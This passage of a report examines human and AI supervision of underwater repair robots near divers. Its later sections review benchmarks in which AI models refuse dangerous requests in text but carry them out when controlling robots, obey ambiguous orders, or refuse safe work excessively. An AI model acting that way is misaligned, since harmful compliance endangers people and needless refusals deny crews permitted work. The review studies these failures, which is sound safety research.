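| Low-orbit satellite | 0.03 to 0.1 s | Tens to hundreds of megabits per second | Live video |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.5 to 0.7 s | A few to tens of megabits per second | Compressed video |
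| Underwater sound, 1 km | 1.3 s | Hundreds of bits to tens of kilobits per second | Short reports and commands |

Distance explains most of the difference in delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, and an image and its reply cover that distance four times, which takes nearly half a second even at the speed of light. Underwater robots without a cable depend on sound because radio waves fade within a short distance under water, and sound travels through seawater at only about 1,500 metres per second. Compressing and displaying video adds further delay on any link.

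The data rate matters as much as the delay. Over an acoustic link of 10 kilobits per second, a 100-byte position report takes less than a tenth of a second to send, but a 200-kilobyte photograph takes 160 seconds. Someone supervising an untethered robot over such a link therefore mostly reads reports. OECI, an American ocean exploration institute, similarly distinguishes uncrewed surface vessels, which can follow a planned mission while someone ashore watches for problems, from ROVs, which may need real-time control of their thrusters and arms.

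In *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 30 people steer a simulated ROV through a flooded industrial building with delays of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. With the ordinary camera view, performance clearly began to worsen at 0.5 seconds. At 1 second, pilots spent more than five times as much of the journey touching the structure as with no delay.

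A communications link can also fail completely. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation of inland ships and concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position. An ROV has no crew on board, so the fallback has to be built into the robot.

### Eight seconds to reach a diver

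Suppose a software error sends the robot towards a diver who is 4 metres away, the minimum distance IMCA recommends. At 0.5 metres per second, it reaches the diver in 8 seconds. The table compares three ways of stopping the robot, all with assumed times. The 0.6 seconds for the link covers sending both the image and the stop order, and would be plausible for a geostationary satellite.

| Seconds needed | Supervisor watching this robot | Supervisor watching another robot | Guard on the robot |
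|---|---|---|---|
| Switching attention | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Noticing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Deciding | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Link | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stopping | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **7.1** | **12.1** | **2.0** |
| **Time left out of 8 s** | **0.9** | **4.1 too late** | **6.0** |

A supervisor who is already watching the right screen can stop the robot before it hits the diver, with 0.9 seconds to spare. If the supervisor first has to turn from another robot and work out what this one is doing, the stop order arrives after 10.6 seconds, when the robot has already hit the diver. The guard stops the robot within a metre.

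Even the 0.9 seconds may not hold, because people's reaction times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments in which drivers took over from automated cars. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers also have an advantage over a robot supervisor because they are in the vehicle and can see the road.

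Ships may be a closer comparison. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of around 20 seconds or more for a safe takeover by someone already in the control room. If the robot supervisor needed 20 seconds to notice and decide, the total would be 22.1 seconds. The divers would have to stay just over 11 metres away, or the robot would have to move at no more than 0.18 metres per second.

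A speed limit near divers is worth having because it gives everyone more time. Neither the limit nor the stop button helps if the robot is drifting without thrust, so the crew should still park it before the divers arrive.

A machine therefore has to do the emergency stopping. The supervisor can still provide a weak second layer of protection. If surprise tests showed that the supervisor was late one time in ten, that would only just reach the bottom of SIL 1. The supervisor and the planner may also rely on the same position sensor. If that sensor wrongly shows the robot at rest, neither will detect a need to stop the robot, which is a common-cause failure.

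### How many robots one person can handle

Companies want one person to supervise several robots, since much of the saving from autonomy depends on it. The usual estimate is called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to the robot. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten robots (1 + 9 ÷ 1).

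Better software increases fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, by lengthening neglect time, the time a robot can work unattended. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Results for other tasks are much higher. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, though they thought the limit depended heavily on the task.

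The fan-out formula uses averages, but accidents often depend on what happens at one moment. Adding the 5-second switch of attention to the one-minute interaction reduces fan-out only from 10 to 9.3. In the time budget, the same 5 seconds determine whether the robot stops before it hits the diver.

Average workload also doesn't show how often robots will need help at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while learning to handle objects. The most demanding task required 42 seconds of help in a 1,365-second run. Ten such robots would keep one person busy about 31% of the time, but the paper cautions that this figure puts no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If the robots needed help independently of one another, about one call in four would come while the person was already helping another robot. The second robot can pause in a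 laboratory, but one holding a 300-kilogram actuator in a strengthening current may not be able to wait.

Calls for help from robots at sea are unlikely to be independent. A rising current, a cloud of silt or a failed satellite link can affect every robot on the site at once, so the supervisor may get ten calls together after an hour with none.

Neglect time also changes from step to step, and might be many minutes during the survey. When a moving robot is 4 metres from a diver, the time budget leaves 0.9 seconds, so fan-out is barely above 1. During steps 6 to 8, when the divers are about to enter, at work or leaving, the robot supervisor should not be watching any other robot.

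*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to each supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could manage 5 to 10 drones while keeping track of the mission. Above that, their workload rose and they mostly reacted to alerts. The sample is small, and a drone inspecting a wall is easier to supervise than a robot lifting a load near divers.

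Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people on simulated ships. Participants did worse with three vessels than with one, and worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60.

The Norwegian company Massterly began having each shore operator supervise two ships in October 2025 and started a trial with three in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The ships in the trial still had crews on their bridges as a backup, which a seabed robot does not have.

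### The King's College simulator project

A British project set out to learn how people could move from piloting one ROV to managing several without losing the skills they would need in an emergency. King's College London, the training company SeaBot Maritime and the software developer Frontier Robotics won a government grant of up to £200,000 for the work, listed in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) adds a second aim, to find out whether newcomers could qualify with less experience than the industry now demands.

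The team built its tests around a commercial ROV simulator from GRi Simulations. Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations and Frontier Robotics Feature Human-AI Autonomous Maritime Training* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a simulated Saab Seaeye Falcon, a real ROV, inspects a virtual offshore wind farm. The simulator places corrosion, marine growth, damaged anodes and cable defects at random, so no two missions are the same. Trainers can change the current, the murkiness of the water and the sonar noise. Frontier's navigation software steers the vehicle, with or without help from a person. To see how the person copes, trainers can make the autopilot deteriorate or a camera fail.

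Gordon Meadow, SeaBot's chief executive, said the partners had demonstrated "for the first time, that one operator can safely and effectively oversee multiple ROVs". The announcement gives no figures to support this, such as how many people took part, how many ROVs each person oversaw, how many faults they missed or how quickly they responded. Meadow co-led the project, and SeaBot is now turning the platform into commercial training, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim.

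The statement may well be true of inspection, where a robot that needs help can usually stop and wait. But the project did not simulate repairs with divers in the water, so the statement is not evidence about them. The simulator is a more useful result, because another team could use it to measure what the announcement leaves out.

### Attention, takeover and fading skill

People who watch reliable automation tend to stop checking it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remotely operated ships, describes two kinds of error that follow. Operators miss a problem because the automation gave no proper alert (omission), or they follow an automated instruction that is wrong (commission). A robot supervisor could make an omission error by failing to notice that a robot is drifting when no alarm has sounded, and a commission error by approving work on the wrong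 valve because the planner proposed it.

Boredom by itself may have little effect on how well a supervisor responds. Veitch and colleagues had participants watch passively for either 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong. The longer wait affected their boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is reassuring for a 40-minute dive, but it is weak evidence of how supervisors perform in the tenth hour of a night shift.

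Fatigue and overload seem to be a bigger problem. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an experiment on people who had to take a task back from automation. With the less extensive automation, they were less accurate when they were more tired than usual or than the other participants, and slower when their workload was higher than usual. A supervisor handling several robots is therefore likely to be worst at taking over when it is most needed.

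Taking over takes much longer if the person has to come from somewhere else. Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and some said up to 10. More experienced masters did not report being faster. These estimates are recollections from a small sample, but they suggest that a company should not count an on-call pilot as protection against problems that develop within a few minutes.

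The survey also found that a briefing from an officer was more effective than alarms. In the masters' most stressful calls, the officer's handover was fully effective in 27 of 37 cases and the bridge alarms in only 18. A shore supervisor who takes over from software may have only the alarms, with no officer to explain what has already been tried.

Supervisors' skills could also fade. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that operators who seldom need to intervene will lose their skills and their "ship sense". This is plausible, but the best-known field evidence comes from medicine and is disputed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, the share of unassisted procedures in which experienced doctors detected growths called adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven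 Frontier* (2026) objects that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

ROV companies should still take the risk seriously, because they can measure it cheaply by testing each pilot's manual flying in a simulator before the software arrives and again every few months. The tests would also help with the second aim of the King's project. Veitch and colleagues found that gamers and trained navigators did about equally well at supervising ships, which gives some support for lowering the entry requirements. But a newcomer who has never flown an ROV by hand has little manual skill to use when the autopilot fails.

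### Giving people the slower problems

The case for human supervision is strongest when the danger develops over minutes or hours. At Fukushima, a person found the wrong push pipe in a final check, after the error had gone unnoticed for weeks. In the seabed job, a supervisor with time to think could notice that the tether lies across an umbilical, that the valve on the screen has the wrong tag, or that the platform crew is about to start a test on the same line. Software may miss all of these if nobody programmed it to check for them. The supervisor can also phone the platform, which is often the quickest way to check.

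A company can make that job easier by changing the display. In the experiment by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, software used the ROV's camera to build a view of the vehicle from outside, and moved the viewpoint so that obstacles didn't block it. At a delay of 1 second, the vehicle spent less than half as much time in contact with the structure as it did with the ordinary view. A vest that vibrated near obstacles reduced collisions at a delay of 0.5 seconds but helped little at 1 second. The simulated water had none of the turbulence a real ROV meets, and the outside view may be harder to build in silt, so the view and the vest both need sea trials.

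Supervisors of several robots also need to keep the whole site in view. An early version of *FleetScape* automatically kept the display centred on the selected drone. The pilots said this made them lose track of the rest of the mission, so Xu, Garcia and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom. They also marked a drone under manual control the same way on every display, because people make dangerous mistakes when they are wrong about who is in control.

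Decision support also helps, as participants in the ship experiment did worse without it. For the seabed job, a useful alarm would display "robot 2 moving, 3.5 metres from diver 1, guard has cut thrusters" instead of "position fault". The supervisor would then know what had happened, who was in danger and what the robot had already done.

Training should include failures that the supervisor doesn't expect, with the robot's real delay and several alarms at once. It should also include regular practice controlling the robot by hand. This practice reduces output somewhat, so companies may let it lapse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses a study of this trade-off, in which a firm gives up some current production to keep its workers involved because they will need the skill when the AI fails. Even a well-trained supervisor with six screens to watch and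 a production target to meet may still miss the important one. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), training is not enough unless the interface, the workflow and the organisation also fit the task.

### The European rule from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will set conditions for this kind of supervision from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines with a mode in which they perform all their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator.

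Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

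The regulation requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders, so preventing collisions does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. This is consistent with the time budget, in which only the guard could be relied on to stop the robot in time.

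Some of the wording would be hard to apply under water. The supervisor's controls are allowed to work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and while the protective devices are operational. This is sensible for a remote start, but read literally, it would also disable the remote stop when silt blocks the camera. The ban on operating without an active supervisory function could also conflict with a minimum-risk strategy in which the robot spends nine minutes setting down its load after the link fails. A manufacturer would need to settle both points with whoever assesses the machine.

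It is also unclear whether the rule covers subsea repair robots. The regulation excludes seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units and machinery installed on them. An ROV that works from a ship might fall under that exclusion, but the exclusion is harder to apply to a robot kept in a garage on the seabed. Machinery for nuclear installations is excluded only if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety.

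The EU's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent to do this once AI does the routine work. Under a July 2026 amendment, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) expects the amendment to change how authorities assess AI-enabled machinery, without immediately adding duties for all machinery.

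## When to refuse an instruction

A supervisor who spots a problem in time may still have to say no to the planner, a colleague or a client. In the example job, the planner proposes steps to the diving supervisor and sends commands to the robot, and both supervisors can also give the robot orders. Any of these instructions can be wrong, so people need a rule for refusing the planner, and the robot needs one for refusing the planner or a person. Refusing here means declining a step until someone has met a stated condition, so a refused step may go ahead ten minutes later.

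### Four questions

A diver, a supervisor or a piece of checking software can use the same test:

1. Does the step expose someone to harm?
2. Does a current, independent measurement prove each safety condition?
3. Can the crew undo the step before it hurts anyone?
4. Is waiting safer than acting?

If a step exposes nobody, the ordinary equipment checks are enough. If it exposes someone, it can go ahead when every condition has its measurement. The last two questions matter when a measurement is missing, out of date, or copied from the planner's own record. The crew can stop and reverse the robot as it moves slowly from 12 metres to 10 metres from the divers. But a diver entering the work area needs proof beforehand that the conditions are met, because suction at an open pipe would act before the diver could swim out.

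The fourth question is easy to skip because the answer is usually yes. But when a diver is trapped or short of gas, the answer is no, and a rule that always favours waiting could kill someone.

### "Enter now" and "leave now"

Suppose the planner issues step 7, "enter now", on the strength of an old pressure reading, and there is a 2% chance that the line is still pressurised. Waiting has its own small risk, assumed here to be 1 in 100,000. If both outcomes are fatal, refusing is 2,000 times safer:

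0.02 ÷ 0.00001 = 2,000

That figure compares entering with staying out, but the divers will normally go in later, after a new reading. If each new reading catches 99% of dangerous lines and the wait for it adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, one reading brings the total risk down from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 4,800, and a second brings it to about 1 in 45,000. A third would raise it to about 1 in 33,000, because the extra waiting adds more risk than the reading removes. On these figures, the diver should refuse until there are two new readings and then go. This assumes the readings are independent, since a second reading through the same blocked port would catch no more dangerous lines than the first.

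Now suppose the divers are at the valve and the planner issues the instruction "leave the work area now" because a sensor may have detected the robot moving. Assume a 2% chance that the alarm is right and staying would be fatal, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on the swim back to the bell. The numbers are the same as before, but obeying is now 2,000 times safer, and a diver who asks for proof runs the larger risk while waiting for it.

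People should stay out of a place when the chance of a fatal danger there is greater than the risk of staying out. The risk of staying out is usually tiny, so almost any alarm justifies an order to leave, but an order to enter needs strong evidence that the place is safe.

The rule doesn't work if withdrawal is dangerous. At 100 metres the divers would probably be working in saturation, which means living for days or weeks in a pressurised chamber on the ship and travelling to the seabed in a bell at the same pressure. Their tissues have absorbed all the gas they can hold at that pressure, so a diver who swam straight up would almost certainly die. Bringing them safely back to surface pressure takes several days.

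| Order | Risk of death if obeyed | Risk of death if refused | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enter now" | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 | Refuse |
| "Return to the bell now" | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | Obey |
| "Surface now" | Almost certain | 1 in 50 | Refuse |

"Surface now" is a withdrawal order, but obeying it is about 50 times as dangerous as staying beside a valve that has a 2% chance of killing someone. A withdrawal order should be exempt from proof only if it sends people to a place already known to be safe. The company therefore has to establish before the dive that the bell is a refuge and that the robot and its tether are clear of the way back. The planner's list of possible commands should include "return to the bell" but not "surface" or a vague "leave".

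### The legal right to refuse

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, set an international baseline in its *Convention concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* (1981), usually called Convention 155. Malaysia's workplace safety regulator, DOSH (2026), reproduces Article 13 in a handbook on workers' rights. The article protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a work situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Under Article 19, the employer cannot make them return while the danger continues.

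In Britain, section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from penalties such as lost pay if they leave, or refuse to return to, a place where they reasonably believe they are in serious and imminent danger that they could not be expected to avert. Section 100 makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for the same reason, but contractors often hire divers job by job, and a freelance diver may not count as an employee.

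American law gives workers a narrower right to refuse dangerous work onshore than offshore. A federal rule, 29 CFR 1977.12, protects employees who refuse in good faith to expose themselves to a real danger of death or serious injury, but only if they have no reasonable alternative and there is too little time to call the regulator. Where possible, they must also have asked the employer to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), in which two men had refused to step onto a wire screen less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died.

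Offshore, US operators must also give people stop-work authority, the power to halt a job as well as to decline a part in it. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists it among the required parts of an operator's safety and environmental management programme (SEMS). Section 250.1930, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, gives it to all personnel, without fear of reprisal. It applies to any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Work may resume only when the person on the facility with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is absent or over, and someone must record that decision in writing, according to FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*

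These protections fit the "enter now" case imperfectly. A diver who refuses because a pressure reading is an hour old knows only that nobody has shown the line to be safe, not that it is dangerous. A court might or might not accept that as a reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger. A company that wants divers to use the four-question test should therefore write into their contracts that a missing measurement is reason enough to refuse.

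### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A single cut-off switch would probably not be enough for an underwater robot, because its safe state changes from step to step.

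These requirements cover the design and supply of the system. They don't protect the pay or job of someone who overrides it, and a diver may not be one of the people assigned to oversee it. A company could comply fully by giving the override to a supervisor ashore.

No one has to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves Article 14 out of the few provisions of the Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, so machinery will get equivalent rules of its own by 2 August 2028.

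The rules that apply to a planner could depend on how its maker sells it. Annex III covers safety components used in the supply of gas, so a stand-alone planner for work on a gas line might fall under Article 14 from December 2027. The same software inside a robot sold as machinery would instead come under the new machinery rules when they take effect. Calling the planner a productivity tool would probably not exempt it from both. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, but not anything whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a faulty planner could send divers to a pressurised valve.

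### Why people obey anyway

A right to stop work does little if people are afraid to use it. Lloyd's Register interviewed workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in March 2010, the month before it exploded. Only about half felt they could report actions leading to a risky situation without reprisal, according to a New York Times report that July.

Divers also face pressure because most refusals turn out to be unnecessary. If there is a 2% chance that the line is dangerous, 49 out of 50 refusals will be. Each delays an expensive ship, and everyone on board can see who caused the delay, but nobody sees the death that the fiftieth refusal prevents. A manager who judges refusals by their outcomes will criticise divers for a choice that was 2,000 times safer, and the divers will learn to stop refusing. It is fairer to judge a refusal by whether the measurement was missing when the diver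 refused.

A planner could make refusing harder. A diver can argue with a human supervisor, but with a planner they face a screen on which every condition is green, and perhaps a clock counting the delay. Divers also have little evidence of their own, because they can rarely sense a pressure difference before it is too late. The display should show when and how the crew obtained each reading. The default should be to stay out, so that an unsure diver can refuse by saying nothing. The contract can include paid time for a certain number of refusals, so that nobody loses money over an ordinary one.

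### Commands a robot should reject

Research on robots that turn down commands is older than the language models that now plan for them. In 2015 Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described a mechanism that let a robot reject an order and explain why. They proposed five conditions for accepting one, which apply to step 9 of the seabed job as follows:

| Condition | Question for the robot | In step 9 |
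|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | It has the procedure for this model of actuator |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to? | The current is within its limit |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it now? | It has no unfinished task or other load |
| Role | Does this person have the authority to order it? | The diving supervisor has approved the return |
| Permissibility | Would it break a rule? | Both divers are clear, and the locks are on |

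The first three conditions concern whether the order is feasible, so a robot that checked only those would carry out a well-specified order to crush someone. The role condition matters because several people can instruct the robot at once, but under IMCA's guidance only one of them may allow it to move near divers.

IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes one demonstration in which a small humanoid on a table refused to walk forward because it would fall off the edge. It walked after the experimenter promised to catch it. This was a reasonable way to show that new information can change a refusal, but a repair robot should not accept a promise as proof. If it receives a similar assurance, such as "The divers are clear, go ahead", it should wait for the diving supervisor's confirmation and a sensor reading.

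*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, a later review by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, also considers how a robot should phrase a rejection. In a control room, the wording should above all make the reason clear.

### Tests of whether models recognise physical danger

The permissibility condition is the hardest to program because no list of rules covers every danger. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether large AI models could use their general knowledge to identify dangers that the rules miss.

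*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. The researchers used AI to turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, which people then labelled. For another 164 images, the model was given a limit of the robot's body, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle.

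The three largest models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Top models scored only 74% on judging how a proposed action would affect the danger. Video was harder than text, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. On the images, models broke the stated limit between 38.6% and 75% of the time, most often when it concerned the shape and type of the gripper. A seabed planner would have to judge gripper limits at every lift. These models are more than a year old, but later tests still show a gap between recognising a danger and handling it.

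In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of images. For each one, the model could proceed, proceed under stated constraints, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To score, it had to choose the right response, identify any risk and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

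It never agreed to a harmful goal. Its most common fault was excessive caution. It failed to simply proceed in 42.1% of the sequences where that was the right answer. GPT-6 Astra did this less often, in 26.3% of those sequences. But when it had correctly decided to proceed under constraints and identified the risk, it handled the risk inadequately 27.1% of the time. The benchmark uses generated images, and no robot acted on the answers.

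In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hold back when given orders that a robot should not carry out because they make no sense or are impossible, such as "move the wooden block" when there are several. The best model held back on only 39% of 6,069 such orders, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, on 16.5%. Better prompts raised Gemini's rate to 93.6%. Such orders are mostly harmless in a kitchen, but "remove the actuator" has the same defect when the robot is beside two identical valves. Every order in the set calls for holding back, so a high score does not show that a model will still carry out a clear order.

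### Refusing in text and complying in action

In all these tests, a model says what it would do. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) instead gave seven models control of a simulated two-armed robot, and six of them control of a real one. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a lithium power bank in water, and bleach and ammonia in the same cup. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when controlling the simulated robot, depending on the type of control. On the real robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the position of the gripper and in 41% of 252 trials when they commanded the joints. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

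Missing information does not explain the drop. When the simulated robot's prompt included the same list of objects as the text request, models never refused the order to put the can on the burner, but they refused it in 51 of 70 text trials. On the real robot, Sun and colleagues found that the model sometimes misidentified an object and sometimes identified it but did not work out what would happen to it. In 174 runs where the model complied with the burner order, the transcripts contained no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability.

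Of the five tasks, the burner task is the most like a seabed repair, because the danger comes from gas pressure that a camera cannot show. A model that can explain differential pressure in conversation may still send a diver to a vented pipe when its task is to finish the job. An operator should therefore not count refusals in conversation as evidence of safety, and should test the model in the control loop it will use.

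*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) suggests that the control loop is part of the reason a robot's model fails to refuse harmful instructions. GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm through software that prompted it only for the next movement towards the user's goal. It could stop by using a "give_up" command, but this was meant for goals it could not achieve. In 15 trials of harmful household orders, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, the model refused none, completed four and failed at the other 11 through clumsiness. Possible harm came up in 3 of 464 calls to the model.

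Grover then asked the same model separately whether it would carry out each instruction, using the camera images from the start of each trial. It refused all 15 harmful orders and none of the 15 harmless ones. The result is encouraging for such a simple change, but Grover ran the check on recorded images rather than in a live loop, and the wording of the orders made the dangers easy to recognise. Refusing 15 out of 15 harmful orders is also consistent with a true refusal rate as low as 80%, whereas even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a success rate above 90%.

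### A checker that can veto the planner

Having a model check its own proposal leaves a common-cause failure. If the model fails to recognize that a vented pipe can pull a diver in, it will propose the entry and then approve it. A second model from another company would help somewhat, though it may have been trained on much the same text. The small rule-based checker described earlier makes a better veto, but it misses any hazard that nobody wrote down. A model could therefore be useful as an additional checker, allowed to block a step but never to approve one that the rules reject. Its errors can then delay work but not remove a protection, provided that a block never interrupts an action halfway.

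Google DeepMind is developing models for a similar role. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that includes tests of whether a supervising model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, since it does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. On the seabed, that would depend on the permit and the diving supervisor.

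Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model, when supervising a humanoid, can halt it if a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear. A robot working beside divers should not restart automatically, because a diver may only have moved out of the camera's view. Google DeepMind describes its models' stopping feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it also tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, so relying on this model to protect divers would go against the company's terms.

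### Needless refusals

A cautious checker can itself create danger. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the planner's orders is unsafe, and that a checker catches it but also objects to 42% of the safe ones, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in the EmbodiSafety sequences. Out of 100 orders, the crew would get one justified objection and about 42 needless ones. They would soon approve every order by reflex, including the unsafe one.

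Safety training can make models restrict harmless goals more often. After Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, both scored better overall and stopped accepting harmful goals in the sequences, but they restricted 71.9% of the harmless ones.

The consequences of a needless refusal depend on when it happens. Before step 7, the divers are in the bell and the robot is parked, so a strict checker is acceptable because a needless refusal only means a few minutes' delay and a new reading. During a lift, a needless refusal could leave a heavy load hanging in a current. It makes sense to set the refusal threshold separately for each step, with the strictest checks at the hold points, where waiting is safe.

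When the checker objects to one of the planner's orders, it should, where possible, propose a change that would make the order acceptable. Many orders will need only a constraint, such as a lower speed or a new reading first. Crews are more likely to respect a checker that requests a two-minute measurement than one that rejects the whole step.

### Refusing halfway through

When a robot refuses an instruction in mid-task, the refusal has to include a next action, normally the minimum-risk strategy for that step. A robot holding a 300-kilogram actuator, for example, still has a suspended load to deal with after it refuses to continue. US offshore rules similarly require the person in charge to ensure that any work stoppage is orderly and safe.

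*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains software agents to plan, check and then either act or refuse. A refusal ends the task with a written justification, which suits an agent handling files, but a robot's refusal would need to start a safe retreat. The agents also learn when a safety check is worth the effort, whereas a robot's check at a hold point should be compulsory.

Models seem poor at reversing a decision to proceed once they have started a task. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded on the real robot came mid-task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. Repeating the check before every action that the crew cannot undo would be a sensible precaution, but Grover's results cover only the first decision, so they can't show how well this would work.

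The robot must also decide whether to deal with a failure itself or call a person. In the EmbodiSafety sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in 22.2% of the cases it could have resolved alone, and tried to resolve 5.7% of the cases that needed a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, tried to resolve 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. With divers nearby, it is better to call too often than too rarely, but this relies on someone being free to answer and the link working.

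People also leave work unfinished. If a diver leaves with the seal half fitted, the record should show the seal as "unknown" and the planner should not offer step 9 until someone inspects it.

### Who may overrule a refusal

If anyone can overrule a refusal, it protects nobody, but a refusal that no one can overrule may itself become dangerous. A reasonable division for the example job would be:

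| Refusal | Who may overrule it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A diver declines to enter | Nobody | The diver may agree after seeing new evidence |
| The diving supervisor rejects the planner's step | Nobody during the dive | The planner may propose the step again with a new measurement |
| The checker blocks a step that would expose people | The diving supervisor and a named engineer together | A new measurement that does not come from the planner |
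| The checker blocks the robot from approaching a trapped diver | The diving supervisor alone | Waiting is more dangerous than acting |

The first row still allows a familiar abuse, in which the company replaces a diver who refuses with a more willing one. Anyone asked to take over should first hear that a colleague refused, and why. Software designed to keep a job moving might well look for a replacement on its own, and the planner must never do this.

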